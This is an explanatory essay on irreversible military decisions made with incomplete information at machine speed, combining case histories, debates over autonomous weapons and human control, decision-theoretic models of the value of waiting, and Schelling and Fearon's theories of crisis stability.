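# Irreversible military actions, incomplete information and escalation at machine speed

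## What makes a military action irreversible, and where speed comes in

An irreversible military action is one whose effects nobody can undo, or can undo only with far more effort and resources than the action itself took, such as a missile strike on an occupied house. Commanders usually decide on such actions with incomplete information, meaning that they do not know every relevant fact about the situation, such as the identity of an aircraft, or about what the other side intends. Strategists worried about this combination throughout the Cold War, when a misread radar screen could in principle have started a nuclear exchange. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort sensor data, propose targets and, in some weapons, choose what to hit. Parts of this work run at machine speed, meaning that sensing, deciding and acting happen too fast for people to review each step before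 the next one follows. An error that someone would once have caught may now take effect before anyone can stop it.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Jamming, which means drowning a radio link in noise, is near the bottom of the scale because the link comes back when the operator switches the jammer off. Opinio Juris' *Silent Signals* (2026) describes jamming and spoofing (sending a false signal) as reversible, cheap and hard to attribute. But messages do not get through while the link is jammed, and if one of them was an order to cease fire, the loss may be permanent. Rowe (2010), in *Towards Reversible Cyberattacks*, makes the same point about computers. The victim of an attack on data can restore the damaged files from a backup, but a hospital patient can die if a computer-controlled respirator stalls in the meantime.

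An aircraft on its way to a target is a little harder to take back. Its commander can recall it until the crew release a weapon, but by then it has used some fuel and the other side may have seen it coming. Boarding a ship is harder to reverse. The boarding party can leave and its government can pay compensation, but another country has watched foreign troops seize its vessel, and nothing can undo the death of a sailor shot in the scuffle. Destroying a building with people inside is harder still to reverse, because rebuilding it does not bring back the dead. Using a nuclear weapon is the least reversible of these actions. It would cause deaths on the scale of a city, contaminate the ground, and end a record of non-use in war that has held since 1945.

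Attacks on satellites differ in how lasting their effects are. Jamming a satellite leaves nothing behind, whereas blowing one up leaves fragments that orbit for years. *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (Secure World Foundation, 2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from American, Russian, Chinese and Indian weapons tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. It also finds that states are using only non-destructive methods in active conflicts. This may reflect restraint about irreversible acts, but it could also be self-interest, since debris threatens the attacker's own satellites.

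How reversible an act is also depends on whether one is trying to undo its physical effect, its political consequence, or what the other side now believes. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. According to RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a study of escalation written for the US Air Force, British bombers raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz, the long bombing campaign against British cities. London could repair the damage from one small raid, but doing so did not undo the political consequence.

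A military action can change an adversary's beliefs even when no one meant it as a message. Late in NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose cruise missiles for one target purely because they suited the job. According to RAND, Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders read the choice as a major escalation. Even if NATO had gone back to ordinary bombs the next morning, those leaders would still have learned, or thought they had learned, something new about NATO.

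This is why an act that does no lasting physical harm can still be hard to take back. The cyberattacks on Georgia in August 2008 coincided with a Russian invasion, so an officer whose screens go blank has some reason to expect troops. Reversibility is still useful in bargaining. In C4ISRNET's *Why reversible cyberattacks could become standard in digital warfare* (2018), the researcher Max Smeets points out that an attacker who can undo the damage can offer a reward as well as inflict a punishment.

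### Not knowing the facts, and not knowing the intentions

In August 1964 two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin spent hours defending themselves against North Vietnamese attacks that never took place. The United States answered with air strikes, and within days Congress authorised the president to use force in Vietnam. This was ignorance of fact. (There had been a real attack two days earlier, which made the imaginary one easy to believe.)

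The Korean War is the other case. As UN forces drove north in late 1950, American leaders considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Beijing had tried to signal that it would, but the signal was too subtle, and Beijing did not realise that Washington had missed it. Historians long assumed that the UN approach to the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, had provoked China. More recent work based on Chinese records, which RAND cites, suggests that the trigger was the crossing of the 38th parallel, far to the south.

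A better sensor can identify an aircraft but cannot measure an intention. Sometimes the intention doesn't exist yet, because leaders often cannot know how they would respond to an event such as the destruction of their satellites until it happens. Even accurate observation of the other side's preparations may not help, because an army digging in can look much like an army getting ready to attack. On this point, James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies writing for the Modern War Institute, draws on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to make itself safer can make its neighbours less safe.

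The most dangerous form of factual ignorance is a false alarm, a warning of an attack or threat that does not exist. In 2018, residents of Hawaii received a false phone alert about an incoming ballistic missile. The usual protection is an independent check, a second test whose errors do not come from the same data, sensor or assumption as the first test's. Two analysts who agree about the same faulty radar track do not provide an independent check, because the same fault can mislead them both.

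### How a conflict grows

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. RAND counts such a rise as escalation only if at least one participant thinks it crosses a significant threshold. Because thresholds depend on what participants think, a government can cross one without noticing.

Escalation is deliberate when it is intended, as when Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, hoping to strangle the British war economy. It is inadvertent when someone intends the act but does not foresee its effect, as when the UN advance through North Korea brought China into the war. It is accidental when the act itself was a mistake, as with the bombs on London. The Tonkin affair fits none of these categories neatly, because Washington deliberately launched air strikes in response to an attack that had not happened.

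The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Threats may deter a government from escalating on purpose, but a government that does not realise it is making a choice needs information instead. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, training and clear orders. The remedies can also conflict, since measures meant to deter an enemy, such as more armed patrols, create more occasions for an accident.

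*Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, finds few conflicts in history that broke out without policymakers' authorisation. But leaders can authorise force on the strength of a false report, as they did in 1964. The danger is greatest under crisis instability, when each side gains by striking first, so fear of attack becomes a reason to attack.

### Two windows

Speed affects two periods that are easy to confuse. The decision window is the time between the first sign of a threat and the last moment a response would still work. The correction window is the time between a mistaken decision and its first irreversible effect.

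In an invented case, a warship's radar picks up an unidentified aircraft at noon. If the aircraft is an attacker, the ship must launch a missile by 12:04 to stop it, and nobody can call the missile back after launch. The crew need thirty seconds between the captain's order and the launch, so the captain has a decision window of three and a half minutes. The correction window is the thirty seconds after the order, when an officer can still stop the launch by reporting that the aircraft is an airliner.

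A longer-range radar that picks up the aircraft at 11:58 adds two minutes to the decision window but doesn't change the correction window. If engineers instead automate the launch so that the missile leaves one second after the order, the captain has 29 more seconds to decide and the crew have 29 fewer to catch a mistake. A captain who uses the extra time loses nothing, because a message at 12:03:40 now arrives before the order instead of after it. A captain who gives the order at 12:01 is worse off, because news that comes ten seconds later would have stopped the old launch but now arrives nine seconds after the missile has left.

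Some decisions have to be made quickly for reasons that no commander controls. A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, as Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) note in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*. Software that reads the warning sensors faster should leave leaders more of that time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that the gain is as large as it looks, because even a very accurate system will occasionally report missiles that are not there, so someone has to spend time checking its output before anyone acts on it.

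Other windows are short because an organisation made them short. Amoroso and colleagues give the example of Gaza, citing reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call. Anonymous sources in the Israeli military told those outlets that software had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and one said that people spent about twenty seconds on each target before approving it. The Israeli military disputes this reporting and says it assesses every strike. If the sources are right, the software did not by itself impose the twenty-second limit. Checking a hundred targets a day for an hour each would take thirteen people working eight-hour shifts. At twenty seconds each, one person could check all hundred in about 33 minutes. Whether people can review each step depends on how fast the steps come, how many reviewers there are, and how long their superiors let them take.

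### Who decides, and who can stop it

A decision-support system is software that analyses information or proposes targets and options, leaving the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once somebody activates it. A drone that uses AI only to navigate is not autonomous in this sense.

It can be hard to tell whether a weapon counts as autonomous. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) recounts a New York Times investigation, according to which operators directed the drone to the station and its software then picked the object to hit, apparently the propane tanks. Such a drone would probably count as autonomous under the draft in *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), written by a UN expert group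 on autonomous weapons. The draft covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand. A UN transcript of the group's talks confirms that a system choosing for itself within a category set by people is still covered.

None of this is binding yet. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) found no internationally agreed definition. States agreed on the basic elements of one in September. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that in November they gave themselves two years to draft an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

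Military writers often sort systems by the person's place in a "loop". With a human in the loop, a person approves each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. The chance of correcting a mistake depends heavily on what happens when the person does nothing. If an officer who must approve an attack is distracted, or the radio link fails, the attack doesn't happen, whereas it goes ahead if a supervisor is distracted. A supervisor's veto therefore works only if the correction window is long enough to use it. For example, a supervisor who needs ten seconds to recognise an error cannot stop a weapon that fires in two seconds.

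An article in War on the Rocks objects to the whole vocabulary because it implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack. Nobody supervises an artillery shell in flight; people exercise judgment before firing it. American policy takes a similar view, requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", in the Department of Defense's words, and prohibiting no type of autonomous weapon outright. The objection is fair but incomplete. A gunner has usually decided where the shell will land, whereas someone who launches an autonomous weapon may not know which object it will strike, so the judgment before launch has to cover much more.

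A formal right of approval does not guarantee a real check either, because the operator may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The opposite, undue distrust, is called algorithm aversion. Incentives can strengthen automation bias. Amoroso and colleagues observe that an operator who wrongly overrides the software takes the blame personally, whereas one who went along with it can blame the AI.

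### The problem and the objection to it

Waiting before an irreversible act has value because new information can change the choice only if it arrives in time. Decision theorists have tried to calculate this value. Machine speed can shorten the time available for waiting, both before the decision and after it. That complaint was raised at a Washington hearing in September 2026, which is the subject of Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

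The opposing view is that inaction can be irreversible too, since a ship that holds its fire against a real missile may sink. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a Pentagon memo of the same month on approving counter-drone equipment likewise asks commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. Better machines may also identify the aircraft sooner and more reliably than a tired crew would, leaving the captain better informed and with more time to think.

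## What decision theory says about acts that cannot be undone

If information will arrive later, an option that keeps choices open is worth more than its immediate payoff, because only someone who still has a choice can use the information. Two economics papers reached this conclusion by studying land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that a government can develop now, later or never. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest, and called the result the irreversibility effect.

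Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, gives a short version of the argument, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose mining a forest would bring in 10 this year. Next year the government will learn whether the forest holds something valuable, and there is a 30% chance that it does. If so, having a mine there will cost 50 next year. If not, the mine will bring in 40. The mine's average return next year is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 50 = 13, so mining now is worth 10 + 13 = 23. Waiting, and mining only if the forest turns out to be ordinary, is worth 0.7 × 40 = 28. The government should therefore wait, even though mining is profitable on average in each year. If it could turn the mine back into forest, any gain this year would justify mining now. Since it can't, this year's gain has to exceed 15, the expected loss from a 30% chance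 of losing 50.

The government in this example compares average outcomes and is not averse to risk. Waiting helps it only if it can learn something in the meantime. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists the opportunity to gather new information as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

### One alarm and two alarms

Deciding whether to fire at a radar contact has the same structure, but on a scale of minutes instead of years. Suppose that one in every 1,000 contacts a warship picks up is hostile, and that its detector is right 99% of the time for both hostile and harmless contacts. For every 1,000 contacts, the detector will raise about one correct alarm and ten false ones on average, so a contact that triggers an alarm has only about a 9% chance of being hostile.

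Suppose one in 1,000 contacts is hostile, and a detector flags 99% of hostile contacts but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 contacts, 100 are hostile and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. So only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are real. False alarms outnumber real ones because hostile contacts are so rare. Statisticians call the one in 1,000 the base rate. People who forget it will badly overrate a warning of anything rare, and in this case might assume that an alarm is 99% likely to be real.

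Suppose a second detector, equally accurate and with errors independent of the first's, is applied to the 1,098 contacts that the first one flagged. It flags 98 of the 99 hostile contacts and 10 of the 999 harmless ones, so a contact flagged by both detectors has a 98 in 108, or 91%, probability of being hostile. Each independent alarm multiplies the odds that a contact is hostile by 99 (0.99 divided by 0.01), so the odds go from 1:999 to about 1:10 and then to about 10:1.

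Whether the captain should fire also depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the contact is hostile, F the cost of a mistaken shot and M the cost of a missed attack, and assume that a shot at a real attacker always works. Firing then has an expected loss of (1 − p)F, and holding fire has an expected loss of pM. Firing is better when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

fire if p > F/(F + M)

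If F = 1 and M = 20, losing the ship counts as twenty times worse than shooting down something harmless, and the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. After one alarm p is 9%, so a captain who must decide on the spot should fire, although ten out of eleven such shots will hit something harmless. But if M were less than about ten times F, the captain should hold fire after the same alarm.

With these losses, firing after the first alarm has an expected loss of 0.91, and never firing has one of 1.80. If the captain can safely wait for the second detector, it may still repeat a false alarm or miss a real attacker. A repeated false alarm has a probability of 0.91 × 0.01 and adds 0.009 to the expected loss. A missed attacker has a probability of 0.09 × 0.01 and a loss of 20, so it adds 0.018. The total is about 0.03, less than a thirtieth of the expected loss from firing at once.

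### Quasi-option value

Quasi-option value is what the captain gains by keeping the choice open. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares acting with holding off over two periods. Let d = 1 mean taking the irreversible act in the first period and d = 0 mean holding off. B₁(d) is the benefit in the first period. B₂(1, θ) is the benefit in the second period if the act has happened by then, and B₂(0, θ) is the benefit if it hasn't. θ is the unknown fact, such as whether the contact is hostile, and E[ ] is the average over its possible values.

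Someone who holds off and learns θ before choosing again can expect:

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[ max{ B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ) } ]

Someone who holds off but learns nothing has to pick whichever choice is better on average:

V\*(0) = B₁(0) + max{ E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)] }

Someone who acts at once gets the same either way, because nothing learned afterwards can change the choice:

V̂(1) = V\*(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

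Quasi-option value is the difference V̂(0) − V\*(0). The two expressions are identical except that the choice comes after the news in V̂(0) and before it in V\*(0). The difference cannot be negative (by Jensen's inequality), because a person who has heard the news can still do what they would have done without it.

In the radar example the benefits are losses, so they carry a minus sign, and B₁ is zero because nothing happens in the first period. A captain who holds off and learns nothing then chooses between options worth −0.91 and −1.80, so V\*(0) is −0.91. If the second check always gave the right answer, V̂(0) would be zero and the quasi-option value would be 0.91. With the 99% detector, V̂(0) is −0.03 and the quasi-option value is 0.88.

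Fisher also shows that this quantity is formally the same as one the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck derived for business investment, where it is the value of being able to postpone building a factory. One literature had described it as the value of information and the other as the value of flexibility. It requires both, since a captain who can delay launching a missile gains nothing unless new information arrives before the launch.

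The value of being able to decide later varies from case to case. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, estimated it for a Mexican mountainside where researchers had found a perennial wild relative of corn. In their partly hypothetical example, developing the land was expected to bring $3.1 billion in future benefits and preserving it only $0.76 billion. The option of deciding later was still worth $0.33 billion, which a planner who ignored the prospect of further research would have counted as zero.

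### What waiting may cost

So far we have assumed that the captain loses nothing by waiting. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule for investors, which is to commit only when the cost of waiting exceeds the expected value of the information it would bring.

The main risk of deferring is that the warship is hit in the meantime. Let h be the probability that a hostile contact strikes before the second check is finished. The expected loss from waiting is then about 0.03 + 1.79h. With h at 10% it is 0.21, still far below the 0.91 from firing at once. The two are equal when h reaches about 49%. So on these numbers the captain should wait even if a real attacker would have nearly an even chance of striking first, because the contact is probably harmless and the check will almost certainly show that it is.

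If h is above 49%, the captain should fire. At 60%, waiting has an expected loss of 1.10. The check would still greatly improve the decision of a captain who waited for it, but it is worth nothing here because this captain shouldn't wait. Fisher and Hanemann make this distinction in general terms. They define quasi-option value as the value of information to someone who holds off, which may exceed its value to someone free to act now.

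### Two checks with one fault

The 91% figure assumes that the second detector's errors are independent of the first's. If both detectors read the same faulty data and make the same errors, the second confirms all 999 false alarms along with the 99 real ones. The probability stays at 9% and the expected loss stays at 0.91, so any risk the captain took by waiting brought no benefit.

The outcome can be worse if the captain wrongly believes that the checks are independent. Suppose the captain considers the two mistakes equally bad, and so shoots only if the target is more than 50% likely to be hostile. After one alarm the probability is 9%, and the captain rightly holds fire. A second alarm caused by the same fault leaves the probability at 9%, but the captain takes it to be 91% and shoots. The target is harmless in ten out of eleven such cases, and the captain would have held fire without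 the second check.

Most real checks are only partly independent. Suppose the second detector repeats the first one's answer in 10% of cases and works independently in the rest. It then confirms about 109 of the 999 false alarms instead of 10, and the probability after two alarms falls from 91% to 47%. This small overlap has a large effect because 10% is much larger than either detector's 1% error rate. The check is still worth having because it clears most of the harmless contacts and lowers the expected loss to 0.12, but a captain who relied on the 91% figure would be far too confident.

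If some unusual condition can fool both detectors, it limits how much their agreement can prove, even if both become more accurate on ordinary contacts. A radio call to the aircraft or a look through binoculars may be less accurate than a second radar algorithm but still add more evidence, because it fails for different reasons.

### How many looks to take

An observer can make more than two checks. Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked for the American war effort in the 1940s, developed the standard method for deciding when to stop, which he called sequential testing. The observer reviews the evidence after each observation and stops once it is strong enough in either direction, rather than fixing the number of observations in advance.

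The observer measures the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the readings if the contact is hostile divided by their probability if it is harmless. The observer fires when the ratio rises above an upper limit, stands down when it falls below a lower limit, and takes another reading while it lies between them. If α is the acceptable chance of firing on a harmless contact and β the acceptable chance of standing down from a hostile one, the upper limit is roughly (1 − β)/α and the lower limit is roughly β/(1 − α). Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

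If a quick sensor is right only 80% of the time on each look, each "hostile" reading multiplies the ratio by 4 and each "harmless" reading divides it by 4. The rule then means waiting until one kind of reading outnumbers the other by a set amount.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong verdict | Average number of looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 4.8 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 6.6 |

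Each further increase of one in the required lead takes about two more looks and cuts the errors roughly fourfold. The average number of looks stays low because clear cases are settled early. A majority vote over a fixed five looks would be wrong 5.8% of the time, about the same error rate as stopping at a lead of two, which takes three looks on average.

The looks have to be independent, and ten frames from one camera may not be. The base rate also matters. If one contact in 1,000 is hostile, a lead of five "hostile" readings raises the probability that a contact is hostile to only about 50%.

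Recent mathematical work on investment uses the same kind of rule. In *Learning from the past in an irreversible investment problem* (Tolonen-Weckström, 2026), an investor watches noisy data about a project, keeps updating the probability that it is good, and commits once that probability crosses a boundary.

A deadline affects when it is worth waiting before an irreversible act. *Technical Uncertainty in Real Options with Learning* (Al-Aradi, Cartea and Jaimungal, 2018) models an investor deciding whether to pay to extract oil from a reserve of unknown size. In the model, the value of waiting to learn was highest at the start and fell as the right to invest neared expiry, because little time was left to learn.

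This effect can be large, as in the radar example. Suppose there is time for one more independent 99% check, with a 10% chance that a hostile contact strikes during it. The captain should then fire at once only if the probability of a hostile contact is above 31%. If there is no time for another check, the threshold drops to 4.8%, even though the aircraft and the harm from each kind of mistake are the same. By this theory, a captain with less time should shoot on much weaker evidence, and will therefore hit more harmless contacts even when reasoning correctly. This is the clearest reason why the length of the decision window matters so much for irreversible acts.

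### Where the effect weakens or reverses

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gives a short proof that the effect holds for a choice between acting fully and not acting at all. Better information later can raise the value of holding off but cannot lower it, and it does not change the value of acting now. So if holding off was the best choice with poor information on the way, it is still the best choice with good information on the way.

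When people choose how much of something irreversible to do, expecting to learn more does not always make them more careful. Epstein first models a planner deciding how much farmland to pave for highways. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land they pave. In a second model, a person with fixed wealth decides how much to spend now and how much to save, and will learn more about the return on savings before choosing again. Spending is irreversible, yet the prospect of this information may lead the person to spend more now. The information will make the savings go further, and someone who wants a steady standard of living will spend part of that gain in advance.

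The crew of a ship with forty interceptor missiles has a similar problem. If they expect much better data on tomorrow's raids, they can expect to waste fewer missiles tomorrow, which is a reason to use more tonight. But it is also a reason to save some until they know where to aim. Which reason is stronger depends on the details.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, examined the same tension in a society that consumes something possibly toxic, whose harm builds up over time. The society can "learn then act", putting off sacrifices until research shows how large they need to be, or "act then learn", cutting consumption now in case the news is bad. For risks that are small or have only two possible outcomes, they found that the prospect of better science justifies cutting back early only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion. Risk aversion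 measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how much extra they save when their future becomes less certain. With v as the utility function, the condition is −v‴/v″ ≥ 2(−v″/v′).

In a common family of utility functions, the condition holds only if a standard measure of risk aversion is below 1. Econometric estimates of that measure run from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may not hold. In a numerical example by Gollier and colleagues with the measure at 0.5, better information cut early consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when the toxic stock was impossible to remove. With the measure at 2, better information raised early consumption in the reversible case but could raise or lower it in the irreversible case.

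Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argued that the effect holds more widely than these results suggest, because the conditions in the earlier work are sufficient for it but not necessary. They accept two exceptions, one with an oddly shaped benefit function and the other Epstein's saver, when that saver cares a lot about keeping consumption even, but they think neither is likely to matter much in practice. De Lara (2018), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, however, finds that only a restricted class of preferences guarantees caution for every possible signal.

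The disagreement affects decisions about how many missiles to use or how far to advance before the next intelligence report, but not the decision whether to launch a single missile, which is all or nothing.

Waiting can also be irreversible, which is a more serious limit for military purposes. Gollier and colleagues cite work by Charles Kolstad on pollution, in which a firm that installs expensive controls and then learns that the damage is small cannot get its money back. When Kolstad required later controls to be at least as strict as earlier ones, early precaution stopped being the best policy. In the radar example, a ship that holds fire and is sunk cannot fire later. When both choices are irreversible, the fact that a shot can't be recalled is not enough reason to hold fire. The captain has to compare how bad and how likely each loss is, and consider how much the next check would reveal.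 The 49% figure comes from that comparison.

The original argument also assumes that the information will arrive whether or not anyone acts. Fisher and Hanemann state explicitly that research on the wild corn yields the same information regardless of what happens to the land. But people often learn by doing. In *An Irreversible Investment Problem with a Learning-by-Doing Feature*, Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2026) studied an investor who gets clearer data about a project by putting more money into it. Under certain conditions, the best plan is to invest gradually, adding more only as the evidence improves. The military counterpart might be sending a single aircraft to identify the contact, a small commitment that produces information a distant radar cannot, though it may also alarm whoever is being identified.

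*Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect* reports a laboratory study in which subjects made a portfolio decision and then an investment decision. Those who expected more information chose less irreversible positions, as Henry's result predicts. This is encouraging evidence that people behave as the theory recommends, but an investment game is very different from a ship's operations room with an alarm sounding.

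### What the theory leaves out

The calculation needs numbers that a real captain may not have. If one contact in 100 is hostile instead of one in 1,000, the probability of an attacker after a single alarm is 50% instead of 9%. A peacetime base rate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more on the first day of a war, and the captain may not know that the war has started. The harms are even harder to quantify. Setting M = 20 is a judgment about how much the lives of strangers in the aircraft matter relative to those of the crew, and the theory does not determine what that value should be.

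The largest omission in this analysis is an opponent who reacts. A forest's value does not change because a planner decides to wait, but an attacker who knows that the ship always waits for a second check can plan to arrive before the check is finished, or can feed the second sensor a false signal. A rule that minimises losses at a fixed base rate of attack may also change that rate, because the other side's decision to attack depends partly on what it expects the ship to do.

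## Why waiting can also be dangerous: theories of crisis and commitment

A government that waits for better information may be attacked while it waits, because an opponent who expects an attack may decide to strike first. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) analysed this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same fear. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

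### The strike-first threshold

Suppose two hostile governments, Red and Blue, each value peace at 0, being struck first at −100, and striking first at −60, because war is terrible even for the side that starts it. If Red puts the chance of a Blue attack at p, waiting is worth −100p on average and striking is worth −60, so Red does better to strike if p is above 60%. Now suppose Red acquires a faster weapon that destroys most of Blue's forces before they can reply, and so values striking first at −20. Red still prefers peace to any war, but it now does better to strike if p is above 20%.

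Blue can do the same calculation. Suppose both sides have the faster weapon, and each sees a 10% chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own. If that were the only risk, both should wait, because 10% is below the 20% threshold for striking. But suppose Red doesn't know Blue's estimate and sees a 15% chance that it is above 20%, in which case Blue will strike out of fear. The total chance of a Blue attack is then 10% + 0.9 × 15% = 23.5%, and Red should strike. With the older weapons, Blue would have struck out of fear only if its estimate was above 60%. If Red gave that a 1% chance, the total would be about 11%, far below Red's threshold of 60%. Faster weapons thus lower the probability of attack at which Red should strike, and also raise Red's estimate of that probability, because Red knows that Blue's threshold has fallen too.

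Schelling showed that fears do not compound in this way if both sides know the odds. He gave each of two players a known chance of attacking when they should not, through irrationality or a mistake. With his payoffs, a player could tolerate up to a 50% chance that the other would wrongly attack. When both chances were 20%, neither player chose to attack, and worrying about the other's worries added nothing to the risk. When one player's chance rose to 80%, the other had to attack in self-defence, and the first player, foreseeing this, attacked as well, which made war certain.

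A gradual spiral can develop when both sides rely on imperfect warning systems. A system that needs less evidence to raise an alarm misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, such as mistaking seagulls for bombers. A worried government accepts more false alarms, and with them a higher chance of attacking by mistake. Its opponent notices the higher risk and does the same. Suppose each side starts with a 1% chance of a mistaken attack and adds half a percentage point for every percentage point of risk it sees in the other. Both end up at 2%. If they add nine-tenths of a point instead, both end up at 10%, and if they add a full point, the risk keeps growing.

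Both governments would be safer if they agreed to demand more evidence before acting. Schelling pointed out that such an agreement is hard to enforce, because an inspector can examine a radar but not the rule officers will use to interpret its readings in a crisis. The problem remains when software applies the rule, since a programmer can change an alarm threshold in seconds without any visible change to the radar.

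### Where the suspicion comes from

Red's estimate of p depends partly on what Blue buys and where Blue puts it. Even defensive purchases can raise that estimate because of the security dilemma, described in a standard account by the political scientist Robert Jervis. James Johnson (2021) explains in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* that the dilemma depends on how easy attack is compared with defence, and on whether anyone can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Software that tracks mobile missile launchers is hard to classify, because a state can use it to prepare its defences or to destroy the launchers before they fire.

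Johnson also describes what scholars call the capability/vulnerability paradox. An army that fights better because it has satellite links also depends on them. This gives both sides a reason to attack first, the enemy to cut the links and the army to use them before they are cut.

Another political scientist, James Fearon, asked in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) why governments fight when they could agree on the likely result and avoid the losses of war. Suppose two governments claim a territory worth 100 to each. If each has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 10 by fighting, each can expect 40 from war, so both do better with any division that gives each more than 40.

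One of Fearon's answers is private information. Each government knows its own strength and resolve better than its opponent does, but has a reason to exaggerate them, so the opponent cannot simply believe its statements. His other main answer is the commitment problem, in which a government cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain that it will later want to break. An advantage to striking first creates this problem. If whoever attacks first has an 80% chance of winning, each side can expect 70 from a surprise attack, after subtracting its war costs of 10. No division of 100 gives both sides 70, so at least one of them will be tempted to attack. With these costs, a stable bargain becomes impossible once the first striker's chance of winning exceeds 60%.

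Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect AI to make the information problem worse. AI is harder to count or measure than missiles, so two governments may both expect to win. Some analysts also worry that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, making a disarming strike possible. Fearon doubts this, because countermeasures could defeat the attempt. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis. Similarly, in the Red and Blue example, Red acts on its estimate of p whether or not the estimate is correct.

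### Using forces before losing them

If an enemy can destroy a country's missiles on the ground, its leaders may feel they must use them or lose them. One response is launch on warning, a policy of firing when sensors detect an incoming attack, before it lands. This protects the ability to retaliate, but it requires leaders to make an irreversible decision that relies on their sensors being right. In *How to Avert a Nuclear War*, two retired generals, Cartwright and Dvorkin (2015), urged the United States and Russia to hold talks on relieving this pressure and reducing the risk of a mistaken launch.

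The pressure was lower when bombers carried the weapons. According to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, early Cold War radar stations across the far north were meant to give an American president at least an hour's warning, and commanders could recall a bomber in flight. Ballistic missiles give far less warning, and nobody can recall them.

Waiting is much less dangerous for a country whose forces can survive an attack. In Schelling's example, a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter its enemy, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. To leave fewer than 100, the enemy would need just over 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. Missiles on submarines are even safer if the enemy cannot find the submarines. If Blue could devastate Red even after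 a surprise attack by Red, Red's loss from striking first might rise from 60 to 98. Red should then wait unless it was at least 98% sure that Blue was going to attack.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, applies this reasoning to automation. He expects governments to take more risks with AI in their nuclear systems when they are less confident that their forces would survive a first strike. He acknowledges that there is not yet evidence to test this, because armed forces have barely begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems. But if Horowitz is right, protecting missiles better could preserve more time for decisions than slowing down computers would.

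No policy removes the danger entirely. Schelling accepted that a government might act irrevocably on a false alarm, but argued that reducing this risk below some level could create greater dangers. For example, a government that never acted on a warning would avoid mistaken launches but might invite a real attack if its forces were vulnerable.

### Irreversibility as a bargaining tool

A government that cannot retreat may persuade its opponent to retreat instead, so irreversibility can be useful as well as dangerous. Schelling described a buyer who wants to pay no more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows what it is worth to the buyer, so a simple refusal to pay more is unconvincing. If the buyer makes an irrevocable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, then a price of $17,000 would cost him $22,000, and the seller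 has to accept the lower offer or lose the sale. An army that burns the bridges behind it uses the same tactic, because the enemy can see that it cannot retreat.

Such devices could also help with Fearon's commitment problem, since two governments that could bind themselves not to attack would have less to fear from each other. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might make binding commitments easier, for both cooperation and coercion.

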